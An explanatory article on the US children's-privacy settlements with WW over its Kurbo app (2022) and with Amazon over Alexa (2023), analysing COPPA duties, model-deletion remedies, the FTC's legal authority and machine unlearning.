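# The US children's-privacy orders against WW's Kurbo app (2022) and Amazon Alexa (2023)

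## What does US law require of companies that hold children's data?

In 2022 and 2023 the US government settled two cases over data that companies had collected online from children under 13. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million over its weight-loss app Kurbo and had to destroy any model or algorithm built with the children's data. Amazon paid $25 million over its voice assistant, Alexa. It had to delete data and could not train on that data afterward, but it could keep using the models it had already built.

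Both cases rest on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). Congress left the details to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, which set them out in a regulation called the COPPA Rule. The Rule took effect in 2000, and the FTC revised it in 2013 and 2025. Both settlements came between those revisions, so the 2013 version applied, as it stands in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018).

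### Whom and what the Rule covered

The Rule applied to commercial websites and online services, including phone apps and smart speakers. It covered a service if it was "directed to children" or if its operator had actual knowledge that it was collecting personal information from a child, meaning anyone under 13. The FTC judged whether a service was directed to children by factors such as its subject matter, animated characters, music, advertising and reliable evidence about its actual audience. If a service was aimed at adults and its operator did not know that a particular user was under 13, the operator had no obligations to that user under COPPA.

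Kurbo met both tests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), WW marketed the app for children as young as eight, and users picked a fruit or vegetable as their avatar. The app also asked users their age, and at least 18,600 of its roughly 279,500 users up to February 2020 gave an age under 13. The law covered Amazon just as clearly. Amazon sold a children's edition of its Echo Dot speaker, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which held their names and birth dates.

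The definition of "personal information" included names, home addresses and telephone numbers, as well as persistent identifiers, such as a device's serial number, that let a company recognise the same user over time. It also included any photograph, video or audio file that contained a child's image or voice. A recording of a child asking Alexa for a joke was therefore personal information, even if the child never gave a name.

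The last part of the definition covered any other information about the child that the company collected online from the child and combined with one of the listed identifiers. This clause was important in both cases because it covered data that the list didn't name. Kurbo stored children's weight and meals under accounts with a device ID. Amazon stored written transcripts, which the list didn't include as it did audio files, with an identifier that led back to the child's profile.

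### Four duties

Before collecting a child's data, a company covered by the Rule had to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the parent received a notice (section 312.4). This notice had to describe what the company intended to collect and link to a fuller online notice of how it used and disclosed the data. The online notice had to explain, among other things, that the parent could have the child's data deleted, and how. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the Kurbo app gave parents no notice until November 2019, and that WW then put one behind a series of hyperlinks that nobody had to open. Amazon's notice told parents that they could delete their children's recordings, but the complaint alleged that this was untrue because Amazon was keeping the transcripts.

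The Rule also required verifiable parental consent (section 312.5), meaning permission obtained by a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person giving it is the child's parent. The listed methods included a signed form, a card payment, a call to trained staff, a video call, and a check of government identification. A company that did not disclose the data to others could use email with a confirming step. A tick-box without further verification was not enough, and the government alleged that Kurbo's app relied on one until August 2021. The Rule allowed narrow exceptions, for instance when a company used a child's email address to answer a single question and then deleted it.

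Parental consent covered only the practices described in the notice, so a company that later made a material change to how it used the data had to ask again. This matters for training because a company may first consider training a model on its archive years after it began collecting the data. However, the Amazon complaint does not list failure to obtain consent among the violations. WW's alleged violations began at the moment of collection, while the COPPA charges against Amazon concerned what it told parents about deletion and what it did with the data after collecting it.

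Under section 312.6, a parent could at any time review a child's data, refuse to allow further use or collection, and direct the company to delete the data. The company could close the child's account in response, but it had to delete all the data covered by the request. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that, until mid-2019, Amazon responded to deletion requests by erasing the audio but keeping the written transcripts, which its staff could still use to improve the product. After the settlement, the FTC advised other businesses to check back-ups and separate databases whenever they delete a child's data.

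The last duty, and the easiest to overlook, is the retention limit in Section 312.10. A company could keep a child's data "for only as long as is reasonably necessary to fulfill the purpose" of collecting it, and then had to delete it securely. This applied even if a parent had consented to the collection and never asked for deletion. In 2018 the FTC gave businesses the example of a learning app whose subscription a parent doesn't renew. Even if the parent never requests deletion, the company can keep the child's information only while it still needs it, for example for a final bill. A company could therefore meet the notice and consent requirements, honour every request it received, and still break the Rule by keeping old files too long.

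This limit was fairly recent. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, Bedoya (2025) recalled that the FTC only encouraged companies to destroy old data when it first proposed the Rule in 1999, and formally required it in 2013. The requirement did not set a number of days. WW kept children's data indefinitely until August 2021, then switched to keeping it for three years, whether or not anyone was using the account. The government objected to both policies.

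"Purpose" is the weak point in the wording. A speech recogniser can always get better, so a company that gives product improvement as its purpose can argue that the purpose is never fulfilled. Amazon said it kept children's recordings partly to improve Alexa. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and that improving speech recognition did not make it reasonably necessary to keep recordings forever. That seems the better reading of a rule meant to limit retention, but it was one side's argument in a case that settled. The FTC (2025) later amended the section, which now expressly bans indefinite retention.

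### From investigation to court order

The FTC enforces COPPA through the FTC Act, whose Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive practices. Congress provided that a breach of the COPPA Rule counts as a breach of an FTC rule on such practices. The FTC investigates, and if it wants a civil penalty (a fine that a court imposes outside the criminal law), it normally refers the case to the Justice Department, which sues in federal court in the name of the United States. Under *15 USC 56*, the FTC notifies the Attorney General first and may bring the case itself if the Attorney General has not acted within 45 days.

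When the government sued WW, a court could impose a penalty of up to $43,792 for each violation that a company committed with actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances. Each collection, use or disclosure of a child's data was a separate violation. One knowing violation for each of the 18,600 Kurbo users who gave an age under 13 would have made the maximum penalty about $815 million. WW paid about $81 for each of those users. A court was unlikely to impose anything near the maximum, but a company's lawyers have to consider it, which probably helps explain why so few of these cases reach trial.

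Three of the four counts against Amazon came directly under Section 5 rather than COPPA, and covered adult users too. Two alleged false promises that people could delete their location data and voice recordings, and the third alleged unfair privacy practices. This is why Amazon's order covers location data and adults' recordings as well as children's.

Both cases settled before a court heard evidence. The FTC reports that its commissioners voted 5–0 to refer the WW complaint to the Justice Department. The department filed it on 16 February 2022. That same day, both sides signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2022), which asked the judge to approve the terms they had agreed on. The judge approved them on 3 March. In the Amazon case, the government filed the complaint and the proposed order together on 31 May 2023, and the court issued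 its order on 19 July.

Such cases usually settle. Bedoya listed five cases between 2022 and 2024 in which the government accused a company of keeping children's data indefinitely (WW, Amazon, the education platform Edmodo, Microsoft over Xbox, and the messaging app NGL), and all five settled. Disney also settled a COPPA case in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation for Entry of Order* presented the agreed terms to the court.

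The result is a stipulated order, which a court enters on terms both sides agreed to, without a trial or a ruling on the facts. It binds the company that signs as fully as any other injunction, and a court can punish a breach as contempt. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) binds the Amazon companies it names and their successors. Most of its provisions also bind those companies' officers, employees and agents, and anyone else acting together with them, if they have actual notice of the order. Amazon gave up its right to appeal.

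The order has much less weight for everybody else. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The judge who signs such an order checks that the settlement is fair and lawful, but does not decide whether the company broke the Rule or whether the government could have won the same terms at trial. Another company with the same kind of data and model is not bound by what WW or Amazon agreed to, and a judge in a later case would not have to follow either order. Other companies can learn from the orders what the FTC is prepared to ask for, but lawyers and journalists claim too much when they write that "the law now requires" something because WW or Amazon signed it.

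### Why deleting a recording leaves the model unchanged

All four duties concern data, including what a company may collect, what it must tell parents, and when it must delete the data. A trained model is a different kind of object, consisting largely of numbers called weights that determine how the program turns an input into an output. Training is the process of adjusting these weights.

Suppose a six-year-old asks a smart speaker to "play the dinosaur song" and its speech recognition model transcribes this as "play the dining room song". The company stores the recording with a corrected transcript and later trains the model on them. The training program runs the audio through the model, compares the output with the corrected transcript, and adjusts each of the model's weights slightly to make the correct words more likely.

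In a simplified example, one of those weights starts at 0.50, and each recording moves it a tenth of the way towards the value that would suit that recording best. The best value for the child's request is 1.00, so the weight moves to 0.55. The next recording is an adult's request with a best value of 0.20, which moves the weight back to 0.515. If the parent then asks for deletion and the company erases the child's file, the weight stays at 0.515. Erasing the file doesn't change the model, which no longer needs the recording to run.

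The company also cannot remove the child's influence by subtracting the change the recording made. The recording raised the weight by 0.05, and subtracting 0.05 now gives 0.465. A model trained without the child's recording would have gone from 0.50 to 0.47. The results differ because the child's recording had already changed the weight when the model trained on the adult's. The gap is tiny here, but a real recogniser may have millions of weights and train on a vast number of recordings, with each adjustment depending on all the earlier ones. The sure way to remove the child's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without the recording, which can be expensive. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning.

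The Rule did not address any of this. It defined "delete" as removing personal information so that it is "not maintained in retrievable form" and nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. The statute uses similar wording, and the U.S. Code (2024) refers to a parent's refusal of further "maintenance in retrievable form". Nobody can play back a recording of a child from a weight of 0.515. Some models memorise pieces of their training data closely enough to reproduce them, and it is less clear whether the definition covers those. But on the most natural reading, a company that had wiped the audio, the transcript and the back-ups had deleted everything that sections 312.6 and 312.10 required, and it still had a recogniser that was better at understanding six-year-olds. To reach the recogniser, the government had to ask for a further remedy, model deletion, which the Rule did not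 mention.

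## What did WW have to destroy, and why order it?

The Kurbo order was the first COPPA settlement to require a company to destroy models as well as data, although the government never accused WW of building a model. The complaint was about an app that recorded what children ate and how much they weighed, and about how easily children could sign up without a parent.

### How children got into Kurbo

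Kurbo began in April 2014 as a weight-management service for children, teenagers and families. WW bought the company in August 2018 and relaunched the app a year later. Users entered their height, weight, food and exercise. The app used a child's age to calculate body mass index (BMI) and sorted foods by traffic-light colours, with desserts and sugary drinks in red. Most people joined through the free app, while a paid version on the website added coaching.

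Until at least September 2019, new users of the app could sign up either as a parent or as someone "at least 13". According to the lawyers Millar and Marshall, the same screen stated that under US law a child under 13 had to sign up through a parent. A younger child could still join alone by choosing the second option and entering a birth date to match. The U.S. Department of Justice called this a "non-neutral age gate", meaning an age check that shows children which answer will let them in. WSGR, a law firm that advises technology companies, noted that the FTC had never before challenged such a screen under COPPA.

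Hundreds of users who had claimed to be 13 or older later changed the birth dates on their profiles to show they were under 13. They kept their access, and WW began deactivating these accounts only after FTC staff contacted it. By February 2020 WW had removed the words "at least 13" from the sign-up screen. A child who entered a true birth date now saw a message saying that under-13s needed a parent's permission and advising parents who had signed in wrongly to reinstall the app. The government alleged that the new screen still signalled to children that they could get in by claiming to be 13.

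Parents who bought the paid service on the website gave a credit card number, which the COPPA Rule accepts as a form of consent. But the government argued that even this consent was invalid, because WW's notice left out some of the data it was collecting. The complaint combined all of this with WW's indefinite storage of children's records in a single count of violating the Rule. According to WSGR, this was the first time the FTC had alleged a breach of the retention limit.

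Kurbo executive Michael Colosi disputed that the company's past practices had violated COPPA, according to FOX Business' *WW International to pay $1.5M fine, delete kids' personal data*. He said that Kurbo had promptly fixed every gap FTC staff pointed out, had never sold children's data or used it for advertising, and had used it only to help users eat better.

### What the order required

Besides the penalty, the order the court approved on 3 March 2022 set separate terms for data WW already held, data it would collect later, and any models. The law firm Wiley Rein's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the main clauses.

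| What WW held | What it had to do | Could a parent's later consent save it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data already collected from children | Destroy it within 30 days (by 2 April 2022) | Yes |
| Data collected from children in future | Delete it within a year of the last time the user tracked food, weight or activity | No, the limit applied regardless |
| Affected Work Product | Destroy it within 90 days (by 1 June 2022) and confirm this in a sworn statement | The quoted clause has no such exception |

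WW also had to publish a retention schedule for future data, stating why it collected the information and what business need it had for keeping it. If a child last logged a meal on 10 May 2022, WW had to delete that child's data by 10 May 2023, even if the account was still open. WW's previous policy would have allowed it to keep the data for three years.

"Affected Work Product" meant any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with personal information collected from children through Kurbo. The word "developed" excludes algorithms that were only run on the children's data. For example, Kurbo calculated each child's BMI by dividing their weight in kilograms by the square of their height in metres, but that formula was not developed with their data, so WW could keep it. A model trained on Kurbo's food logs to predict which children would stop using the app would be Affected Work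 Product.

The phrase "in whole or in part" is much broader. The order set no minimum share, so a single child's record would have been enough to require WW to destroy a model. Suppose WW had trained a model to predict which members would give up, using 999,700 records lawfully collected from adults in its main programme and 300 from children on Kurbo. WW would have had to destroy the whole model, even though the children's records were only 0.03% of the total and removing them would probably have made no measurable difference to the predictions. WSGR also read the clause to mean that a model had to be destroyed even if the company had lawfully collected most of the data behind it.

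WW could then have trained a replacement on the 999,700 adult records, which the order did not require it to destroy. The new model would have worked about as well as the old one, so WW's loss in this example is the cost of retraining and the time without a model.

Even if the parents of all 300 children had consented within 30 days, WW could have kept only the children's records and not the original model, because the clause on models, as Wiley Rein quotes it, contains no exception for consent. In its announcement, the FTC described the clause a little more narrowly, as covering work product that used illegally collected data. The result is the same under that description, because the COPPA Rule requires consent before collection, and a parent's consent in March 2022 does not make a collection in 2019 lawful. Oddly, the quoted terms seem to have allowed WW to destroy its model and then train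 a very similar one on the same children's records, if their parents had agreed to that use.

### Did WW have any such model?

WW may have had nothing to destroy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* noted that the government had not alleged that Kurbo trained or used algorithms with the children's data, and that nobody had identified any Affected Work Product. The complaint itself does not mention models. It requests an injunction, civil penalties and costs, and, in general terms, any other relief the court thought proper.

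WW does not appear to have said publicly which models it destroyed, if any. Colosi said Kurbo used the data only to help users eat better, but that could include training a model. WW had to send its sworn statement to the FTC, but the terms Wiley Rein quotes did not require WW to publish it.

WW soon lost interest in the app. On WW International's *WW Q2 2022 Earnings Call* (August 2022), management said that WW had bought Kurbo believing it could help Kurbo grow, but that the expected synergies "were not there" and WW was not best suited to meet the needs of children and families. So there is no public evidence that the order removed a working model from use, though people often cite Kurbo as the case in which the FTC made a company destroy its algorithms.

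Davis Wright Tremaine criticised the FTC for including the clause anyway. In its view, the agency had gone beyond the alleged violation to penalise a possible second use of the data, and might now demand model deletion in cases that had nothing to do with models. That is a fair description, but if WW had no models, the clause did little harm, because the company only had to swear that it had none. The clause also let the government settle without first investigating every use WW had made of the data. The concern about future cases is more serious, because the same standard clause could force a company whose main product is a model to delete it.

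### Where the remedy came from

The FTC first used model deletion in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had obtained data about millions of Facebook users through a personality-quiz app. The FTC ordered it to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it. The company had already gone bankrupt, so the order probably had little practical effect, but it gave the FTC wording to build on in later orders.

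In January 2021, the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage app company that was still in business. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had improperly used customers' photos to train facial recognition. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from the photos and videos of users who had not given express consent. The model was central to that complaint, unlike in the Kurbo case a year later.

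Earlier COPPA settlements had come close to this remedy. WSGR cites the 2019 settlement with Google over YouTube, which barred the company from benefiting from children's data collected in violation of the Rule. One could argue that using a model trained on such data still benefits the company, but the company could reply that it was now using only the model, not the data. The Kurbo order ruled out that reply by naming models and algorithms.

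### The case for destroying models

The main argument is that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then acting chair of the FTC, made this argument in a 2021 speech quoted by Millar and Marshall, saying that violators should give up both ill-gotten data and the algorithms generated from it. If a company only has to delete the data, it can collect it unlawfully, train a model on it, and give it up once it is no longer useful. The law professor Tiffany Li, in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), calls the trace that data leaves in a trained model an "algorithmic shadow".

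The second argument is deterrence. *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the remedy as a way to discourage companies from improperly collecting and keeping children's data, much as fines do. It may deter large companies more than fines do, because they could treat a penalty like WW's as a cost of doing business, but few would risk having to withdraw a product that took years to build.

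### Does the FTC have the power to demand it?

The legal objection starts with *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in April 2021. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. For decades the FTC had also used it to make companies return money they had gained unlawfully. The Court held that the section does not authorise such monetary relief, because an injunction is meant to stop conduct that is happening or about to happen.

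Model deletion is also called "algorithmic disgorgement". Disgorgement means surrendering unlawful gains, and it is one of the remedies that the Supreme Court removed from section 13(b) in *AMG*. A company ordered to destroy its model could therefore argue that the FTC is trying to take away past gains by another route. Millar and Marshall list model deletion among the tools that the FTC turned to while it was asking Congress to restore its powers. But the FTC had already used it against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum before the Court ruled, so it did not invent the remedy to get around *AMG*.

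The government's best reply is that deleting a model involves no payment. If a company is still using a model trained on unlawfully collected data, an order to stop concerns present and future conduct, which is what injunctions are for. This argument is stronger for a model in daily use than for an unused one, and stronger for an order to stop using a model than for an order to destroy it.

In COPPA cases the government can also rely on section 19 of the FTC Act, as it did in the Kurbo complaint. Section 19 applies when a company breaks an FTC rule. It lets a court grant the relief the court finds necessary to redress injury to consumers, and *AMG* left that power in place. The government would still have to show how destroying a model redresses an injury to the children whose data went into it. That seems easier to show for a model that recognises children's faces than for one that predicts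 when people will stop counting calories.

WW agreed to its order, so no judge had to choose between these arguments. The FTC probably has a reasonable case when a company still uses a model that depended heavily on children's data. It would have had a harder time at trial with a complaint like the one over Kurbo, where the government did not allege that any model existed.

### When only a little of the data is unlawful

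The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that model deletion can be grossly disproportionate, because a company loses the whole model even if the unlawful data contributed very little to it. He proposes that courts consider how blameworthy the company was, how much hardship each side would suffer, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

The example of the 300 records shows where this objection is strong. WW would lose any accuracy that the model could not regain without the children's data, and this loss depends on how much the data contributed. With 300 children's records in a million, the drop is close to zero, but with 700,000, the replacement would have only 300,000 records to learn from and might be much worse. WW would also have to pay for retraining, which costs about the same whether the company used one child's record or half a million.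 Retraining might take only a few hours of computing for a small model that predicts when members will quit, but it can cost many millions of dollars for a large language model, and then the penalty has little to do with the harm to the children.

Supporters of a strict rule can reply that companies could easily abuse a minimum share. If the FTC tolerated models with less than 1% unlawful data, a company could mix 9,000 children's records into a million and keep the model. Kurbo's share was also much larger than that. At least 6.7% of its users up to February 2020 had given an age under 13, so children's data would have been a substantial share of the training data for a model trained equally on all users. A company that records users' ages can also usually keep children's records out of training. Still, a court could take account of a company's honest mistake without setting a fixed percentage,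 roughly as Wilf-Townsend proposes.

### How would anyone check?

Nobody can tell whose data trained a model by inspecting its weights. Statistical tests can sometimes estimate whether a particular record was in the training data, but they make mistakes and require the tester to have the record. In practice, the FTC depends heavily on what the company tells it. That made the sworn statement important, because a false one exposes its signer to prosecution for perjury and the company to punishment for contempt of court. WW also had to report on its compliance for ten years.

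Even an honest company could have trouble identifying which models to destroy. WW had to destroy the children's data within 30 days but had until day 90 to destroy the models. If it deleted the training files first without recording which models had used them, it could no longer work out what counted as Affected Work Product. This was harder because some children had lied about their age. WW knew about the hundreds who later corrected their birth dates, but not about those who never did, so it could not be sure that a model trained only on data from Kurbo's "teenagers" had not used an eleven-year-old's data. The safe choice would have been to destroy every model trained on Kurbo users' data.

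Engineers often train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. If the larger model was trained on children's data, the smaller one may have picked up some of the same patterns without being trained on any child's records. It is unclear whether the smaller model was then developed "in part" with the children's data.

### Could a company unlearn the data instead?

Machine unlearning would avoid much of the waste if it let a company remove the influence of the children's data and keep the rest of the model. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers, has presented it as a way to reduce the risk of a deletion order. Asia IP, a legal magazine, describes model disgorgement itself in similar terms, as removing data from an AI system so that the data appears never to have been used.

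Unlearning would not have satisfied the plain wording of the Kurbo order, which defined Affected Work Product by how a company had developed the model. If WW had trained a model on 300 children's records and then perfectly removed their influence, it would still have developed the model in part with children's data, and under that wording would have had to destroy it. The FTC could agree to different wording in another case.

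The most reliable form of unlearning requires planning before training starts. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into groups, training a model on each, and combining their predictions. A company might divide a million records into 20 groups of 50,000. If all 300 children's records are in one group, the company can discard that group's model and retrain it without them, using about a twentieth of the computation needed to start over. The other 19 models were never trained on children's records. This would come much closer to satisfying an order like Kurbo's, because the company would destroy every component developed with the children's data. But if the records are spread evenly, with 15 in each group, the company has to retrain all 20 models.

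Most companies train a single model on all their data, and can only try to weaken the influence of particular data afterwards by adjusting the model's weights. This adjustment, called unlearning, takes less computation but may not remove the data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models after unlearning, then again after storing their weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model smaller. Models that had been adjusted to stay useful on other tasks retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but this rose to 83% at lower precision. A regulator who tested only the full-size model would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning had mostly worked.

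## Did Amazon have to delete what Alexa learned from children?

No, the order let Amazon keep every model it had already built. That is a little surprising, because the government's case against Amazon, unlike its case against WW, was partly about training.

### What Amazon kept

Amazon began selling a children's Echo speaker in May 2018 for about $70, along with parental controls and a subscription to audiobooks and games. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, every request to Alexa produced an audio file and a written transcript. By default, Amazon kept both forever, even if nobody had used the child's profile for years. In September 2019, two months after the FTC sent its first formal demand for information, Amazon let users choose to delete recordings automatically after three or 18 months, but it didn't change the default.

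Parents who deleted a recording before mid-2019 had little chance of noticing that Amazon still had the transcript, because selecting "delete recording" removed both the play button and the written text from the screen.

The problem with location data from the Alexa phone app lasted longer. Users' deletion requests did not remove copies in secondary storage, which Amazon employees regularly used to improve Alexa. Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018, wrongly marked it as fixed that October, and did not take corrective action until September 2019. It then found further deletion errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022. The government also alleged that for about a year 30,000 Amazon employees could access users' voice recordings, and that roughly half of them had no business need to.

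Most of this fell under the three Section 5 counts, while the single COPPA count covered only children's data. Commissioner Wilson wrote that she supported the case mainly because of the alleged COPPA violations (*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, 2023).

The government sought civil penalties only for breaches of the COPPA Rule, so the whole $25 million relates to that one count. It comes to about $31 for each of the 800,000 child profiles, while WW paid about $81 for each user it knew to be under 13. Amazon's revenue was more than $380 billion a year, or about $25 million every 35 minutes.

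### Was training a good enough reason to keep the recordings?

Amazon told the government it kept children's recordings to answer their requests, to let parents review what their children had said, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The last reason was plausible. Children speak differently from adults, and the U.S. Department of Justice itself called their recordings a "valuable data bank" for training Alexa to understand them.

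Paragraph 25 of the complaint rejects each of these as a reason to keep recordings forever, including parents' wish to look back at old ones. Its three answers are all about how long Amazon kept the recordings, and none implies that training on children's voices is itself unlawful. Paragraph 25 also leaves open whether a year would have been too long if Amazon had kept each recording for that time, trained on it and then deleted it.

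The government's answer on training is also the least developed of the three, since the government only asserts it in one sentence of the complaint. Amazon could have argued at trial that engineers need old recordings to train a new kind of model from scratch, or to check that an update hasn't made Alexa worse at understanding six-year-olds. The government could have replied that hundreds of thousands of children were constantly supplying new recordings, so Amazon could replace old ones as it deleted them. That reply seems strong for a service as popular as Alexa but would be weaker for a small company with few young users.

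Amazon publicly denied breaking the law. It emphasised parents' control, saying that it obtained verifiable parental consent before enabling the children's service and kept recordings until parents chose to delete them, partly "to provide and improve our services". It also said it had discussed its approach to COPPA with the FTC before the launch.

Most people never change a default setting, which weakens the appeal to parents' control. A parent who had never opened the privacy settings had not decided that Amazon should keep a five-year-old's voice recordings forever, and the retention limit applies even when a parent does nothing.

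Three of the four commissioners who voted on the case wrote in a joint statement about training that "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law" (Meyer, 2023, *Amazon's Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons*). They added that companies must lawfully collect and retain the data they use to improve algorithms. This leaves room for training on children's data if the company meets both conditions.

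### What Amazon had to delete

The order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dealt with old recordings mainly through rules for inactive child profiles. Amazon had six months to set up a process for finding child profiles that nobody had used for 18 months. It must delete the child's personal information within 90 days of identifying such a profile, unless the parent asks Amazon to keep it or the child starts using the profile again.

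If a child last speaks to Alexa on 1 March 2024, the profile becomes inactive on 1 September 2025. If Amazon identifies it that day, it must delete the data by 30 November. But if the child asks Alexa one question in August 2025, the 18 months start again. The order sets no time limit for recordings in a profile that stays in use, so on its terms alone Amazon could keep a recording from 2018 as long as the child kept talking to Alexa. The COPPA Rule's own retention limit still applied to that recording, but the order did not specify what that limit required. An Amazon spokesperson told Meyer that the changes to Alexa were "a small modification", which fairly describes this part of the settlement.

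Amazon must also delete a user's voice and location data at the user's request, and all personal information that Alexa has collected from a child at the parent's request. The order defines "Voice Information" to include full transcripts, which Amazon had kept before mid-2019 even when parents asked it to delete their children's recordings.

However, the definition excludes any recording or transcript that Amazon does not store with other personal information and cannot reasonably link to it. If Amazon had separated a transcript from the child's account before the parent's request, it probably would not have to delete the transcript. Amazon would have a much harder time arguing that it could keep the child's audio, because the order separately lists audio files containing a child's voice as personal information.

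The order's most detailed safeguards cover only location data. Amazon must run a privacy program for that data for 20 years, with yearly risk assessments, staff training and limits on which employees can see it. The order does not require such a program for voice recordings, which the 30,000 employees could access. Amazon must not mislead users about who has access to recordings, and a vice president must certify to the FTC each year for ten years that the company is following the order.

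### The exception for models that already exist

Section III.C contains the order's only restriction on training. After Amazon has deleted the data, it may not use that data to create or improve any "Data Product". The term includes any model, derived data or other tool developed with the voice, location or children's data that the order covers. It also includes any service that such data has improved, which surely includes Alexa itself.

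The next sentence clarifies that the restriction does not limit Amazon's use of any Data Product created before Amazon processed the deletion. Amazon can therefore keep using a speech recogniser that it trained on a child's recording on Monday, even if it deletes the recording on Tuesday.

The exception is easy to defend when a parent consented to the recording and Amazon trained on it before the parent changed their mind. But it also appears to protect models that Amazon improved with data it should already have deleted. If a parent deleted a recording in 2018 and Amazon trained a model on the surviving transcript in early 2019, the order lets Amazon keep using the model because Amazon built it before it finished deleting the data. The same goes for the location data that employees used after users had asked Amazon to delete it. The argument against keeping unlawful gains is strongest for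 models built with such data, but the order has no separate rule for them.

The term "derived data" creates another possible gap. Speech software often converts a recording into a file of numbers that describe its sounds. If Amazon made such a file before deleting the recording, and the file could not identify the child, it would apparently count as an existing Data Product. The order's wording would then give Amazon a reasonable argument that it may train new models on the file, though a court might reject this as a way around the order. If the file were still linked to the child's profile, Amazon would have to delete it at the parent's request, like any other personal information.

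Section III.C also contains a drafting mistake. The section applies to deletions "as provided for in Sections I, IV(A) and IV(B)", but section IV is about the notices Amazon must publish. The duties to delete data on request are in III(A) and III(B). Another part of the order refers to "Provision VII.D", evidently a mistake for VI.D, so the parties probably removed an earlier section while drafting and forgot to update the numbers. The mistake in III.C was in the version they filed in May 2023 and remained in the order the judge signed in July.

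Read literally, the training ban covers only data from inactive profiles. A court would probably correct such an obvious error, especially since the FTC announced that the ban covered data "subject to consumers' deletion requests". But this is the order's only clause on training, and anyone copying it into a contract or another settlement would need to correct the numbers first.

### One recording under both orders

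Suppose a company records a seven-year-old in January, trains a model on the recording in March, and receives the parent's deletion request in June. The two orders work differently, so the two columns use different assumptions. In the Amazon column, the order is already in force and the parent consented to the recording. In the Kurbo column, the company never obtained consent, and a court enters the order on 1 July.

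| Stage | Amazon's terms | Kurbo's terms |
|---|---|---|
| January: recording | The company may collect it | The collection already violates the COPPA Rule |
| March: training | The company may train on it | The model will count as Affected Work Product |
| June: parent's request | The company deletes the audio and transcript | The company deletes them, as the Rule requires |
| After that: the March model | The company may keep using it | The company must destroy it by 29 September |
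| After that: new models | The company may not train them on the deleted recording | The company no longer has the recording |

The parent's request doesn't change what happens to the March model under either order. The company could keep the model under Amazon's terms despite the request, but would have to destroy it under Kurbo's terms even if the parent had never complained, because that requirement depends on whose data went into the model.

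Under Amazon's terms, the company could not have used the recording at all if it had waited until July to train. A company that expects deletion requests therefore has a reason to train on new recordings quickly.

The order against Amazon also seems to let the company keep training the March model on other people's recordings. In September, it might release an improved version that the child's recording had still helped shape. The order bars further use of the recording, but the company would be using only the old model and new data.

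Consent partly justifies the difference between the two orders, since the government accused WW, but not Amazon, of collecting data without valid consent. But it does not explain why Amazon could keep models it had improved with data that users had already asked it to delete.

### How the government described the settlement

When it announced the settlement, the FTC said that Amazon would have to delete certain data and "will be prohibited from using such data to train its algorithms". That is accurate, but the announcement did not mention the exception for existing models, so many readers could have thought that Alexa would lose what it had learned from the deleted recordings. The Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* left the training ban out of its summary of the order.

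Both announcements quoted Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, who said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". This fits paragraph 25, since Levine was talking about keeping data forever. Shortening the quotation to "COPPA bans training on children's data" makes it a claim that the government did not make in the complaint.

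A few weeks later, in a post for businesses, the FTC grouped Alexa with Ring, Kurbo, Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum as cases in which it had obtained orders to "delete or refrain from generating" data products. WW had to delete data products, while Amazon only had to refrain from using deleted data to generate them. The post also warned that companies that misuse data "may well pay with [their] data product", but Amazon did not lose Alexa.

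The commissioners could fairly claim a narrower success. In the 2024 *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya*, Bedoya said the Alexa settlement had made clear that a company's need to train a model does not justify breaking privacy law. No court had ruled on that position, but other companies had good reason to take it seriously because Amazon paid a penalty and had to change how it deletes data.

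### Ring's order did cover models

On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with Ring, a home security camera company that Amazon had bought in February 2018. The FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used the videos to train algorithms without proper consent. The FTC brought the case under Section 5, not COPPA, and Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds.

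The FTC said that Ring would have to delete "data, models, and algorithms" derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required this, but with limits that the Kurbo clause lacked. The Ring order used the Kurbo order's term, "Affected Work Product", for models developed in whole or in part from staff's review and annotation of recordings collected before March 2018. It covered only those that Ring had identified or could reasonably identify as coming from that work.

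Ring had 90 days to destroy those models unless this was "technically infeasible", in which case its chief executive had to name each surviving model and explain under oath why Ring couldn't delete it. Ring also had to destroy any face embeddings (sets of numbers that describe a person's face) it had collected before March 2018, with no exception for infeasibility.

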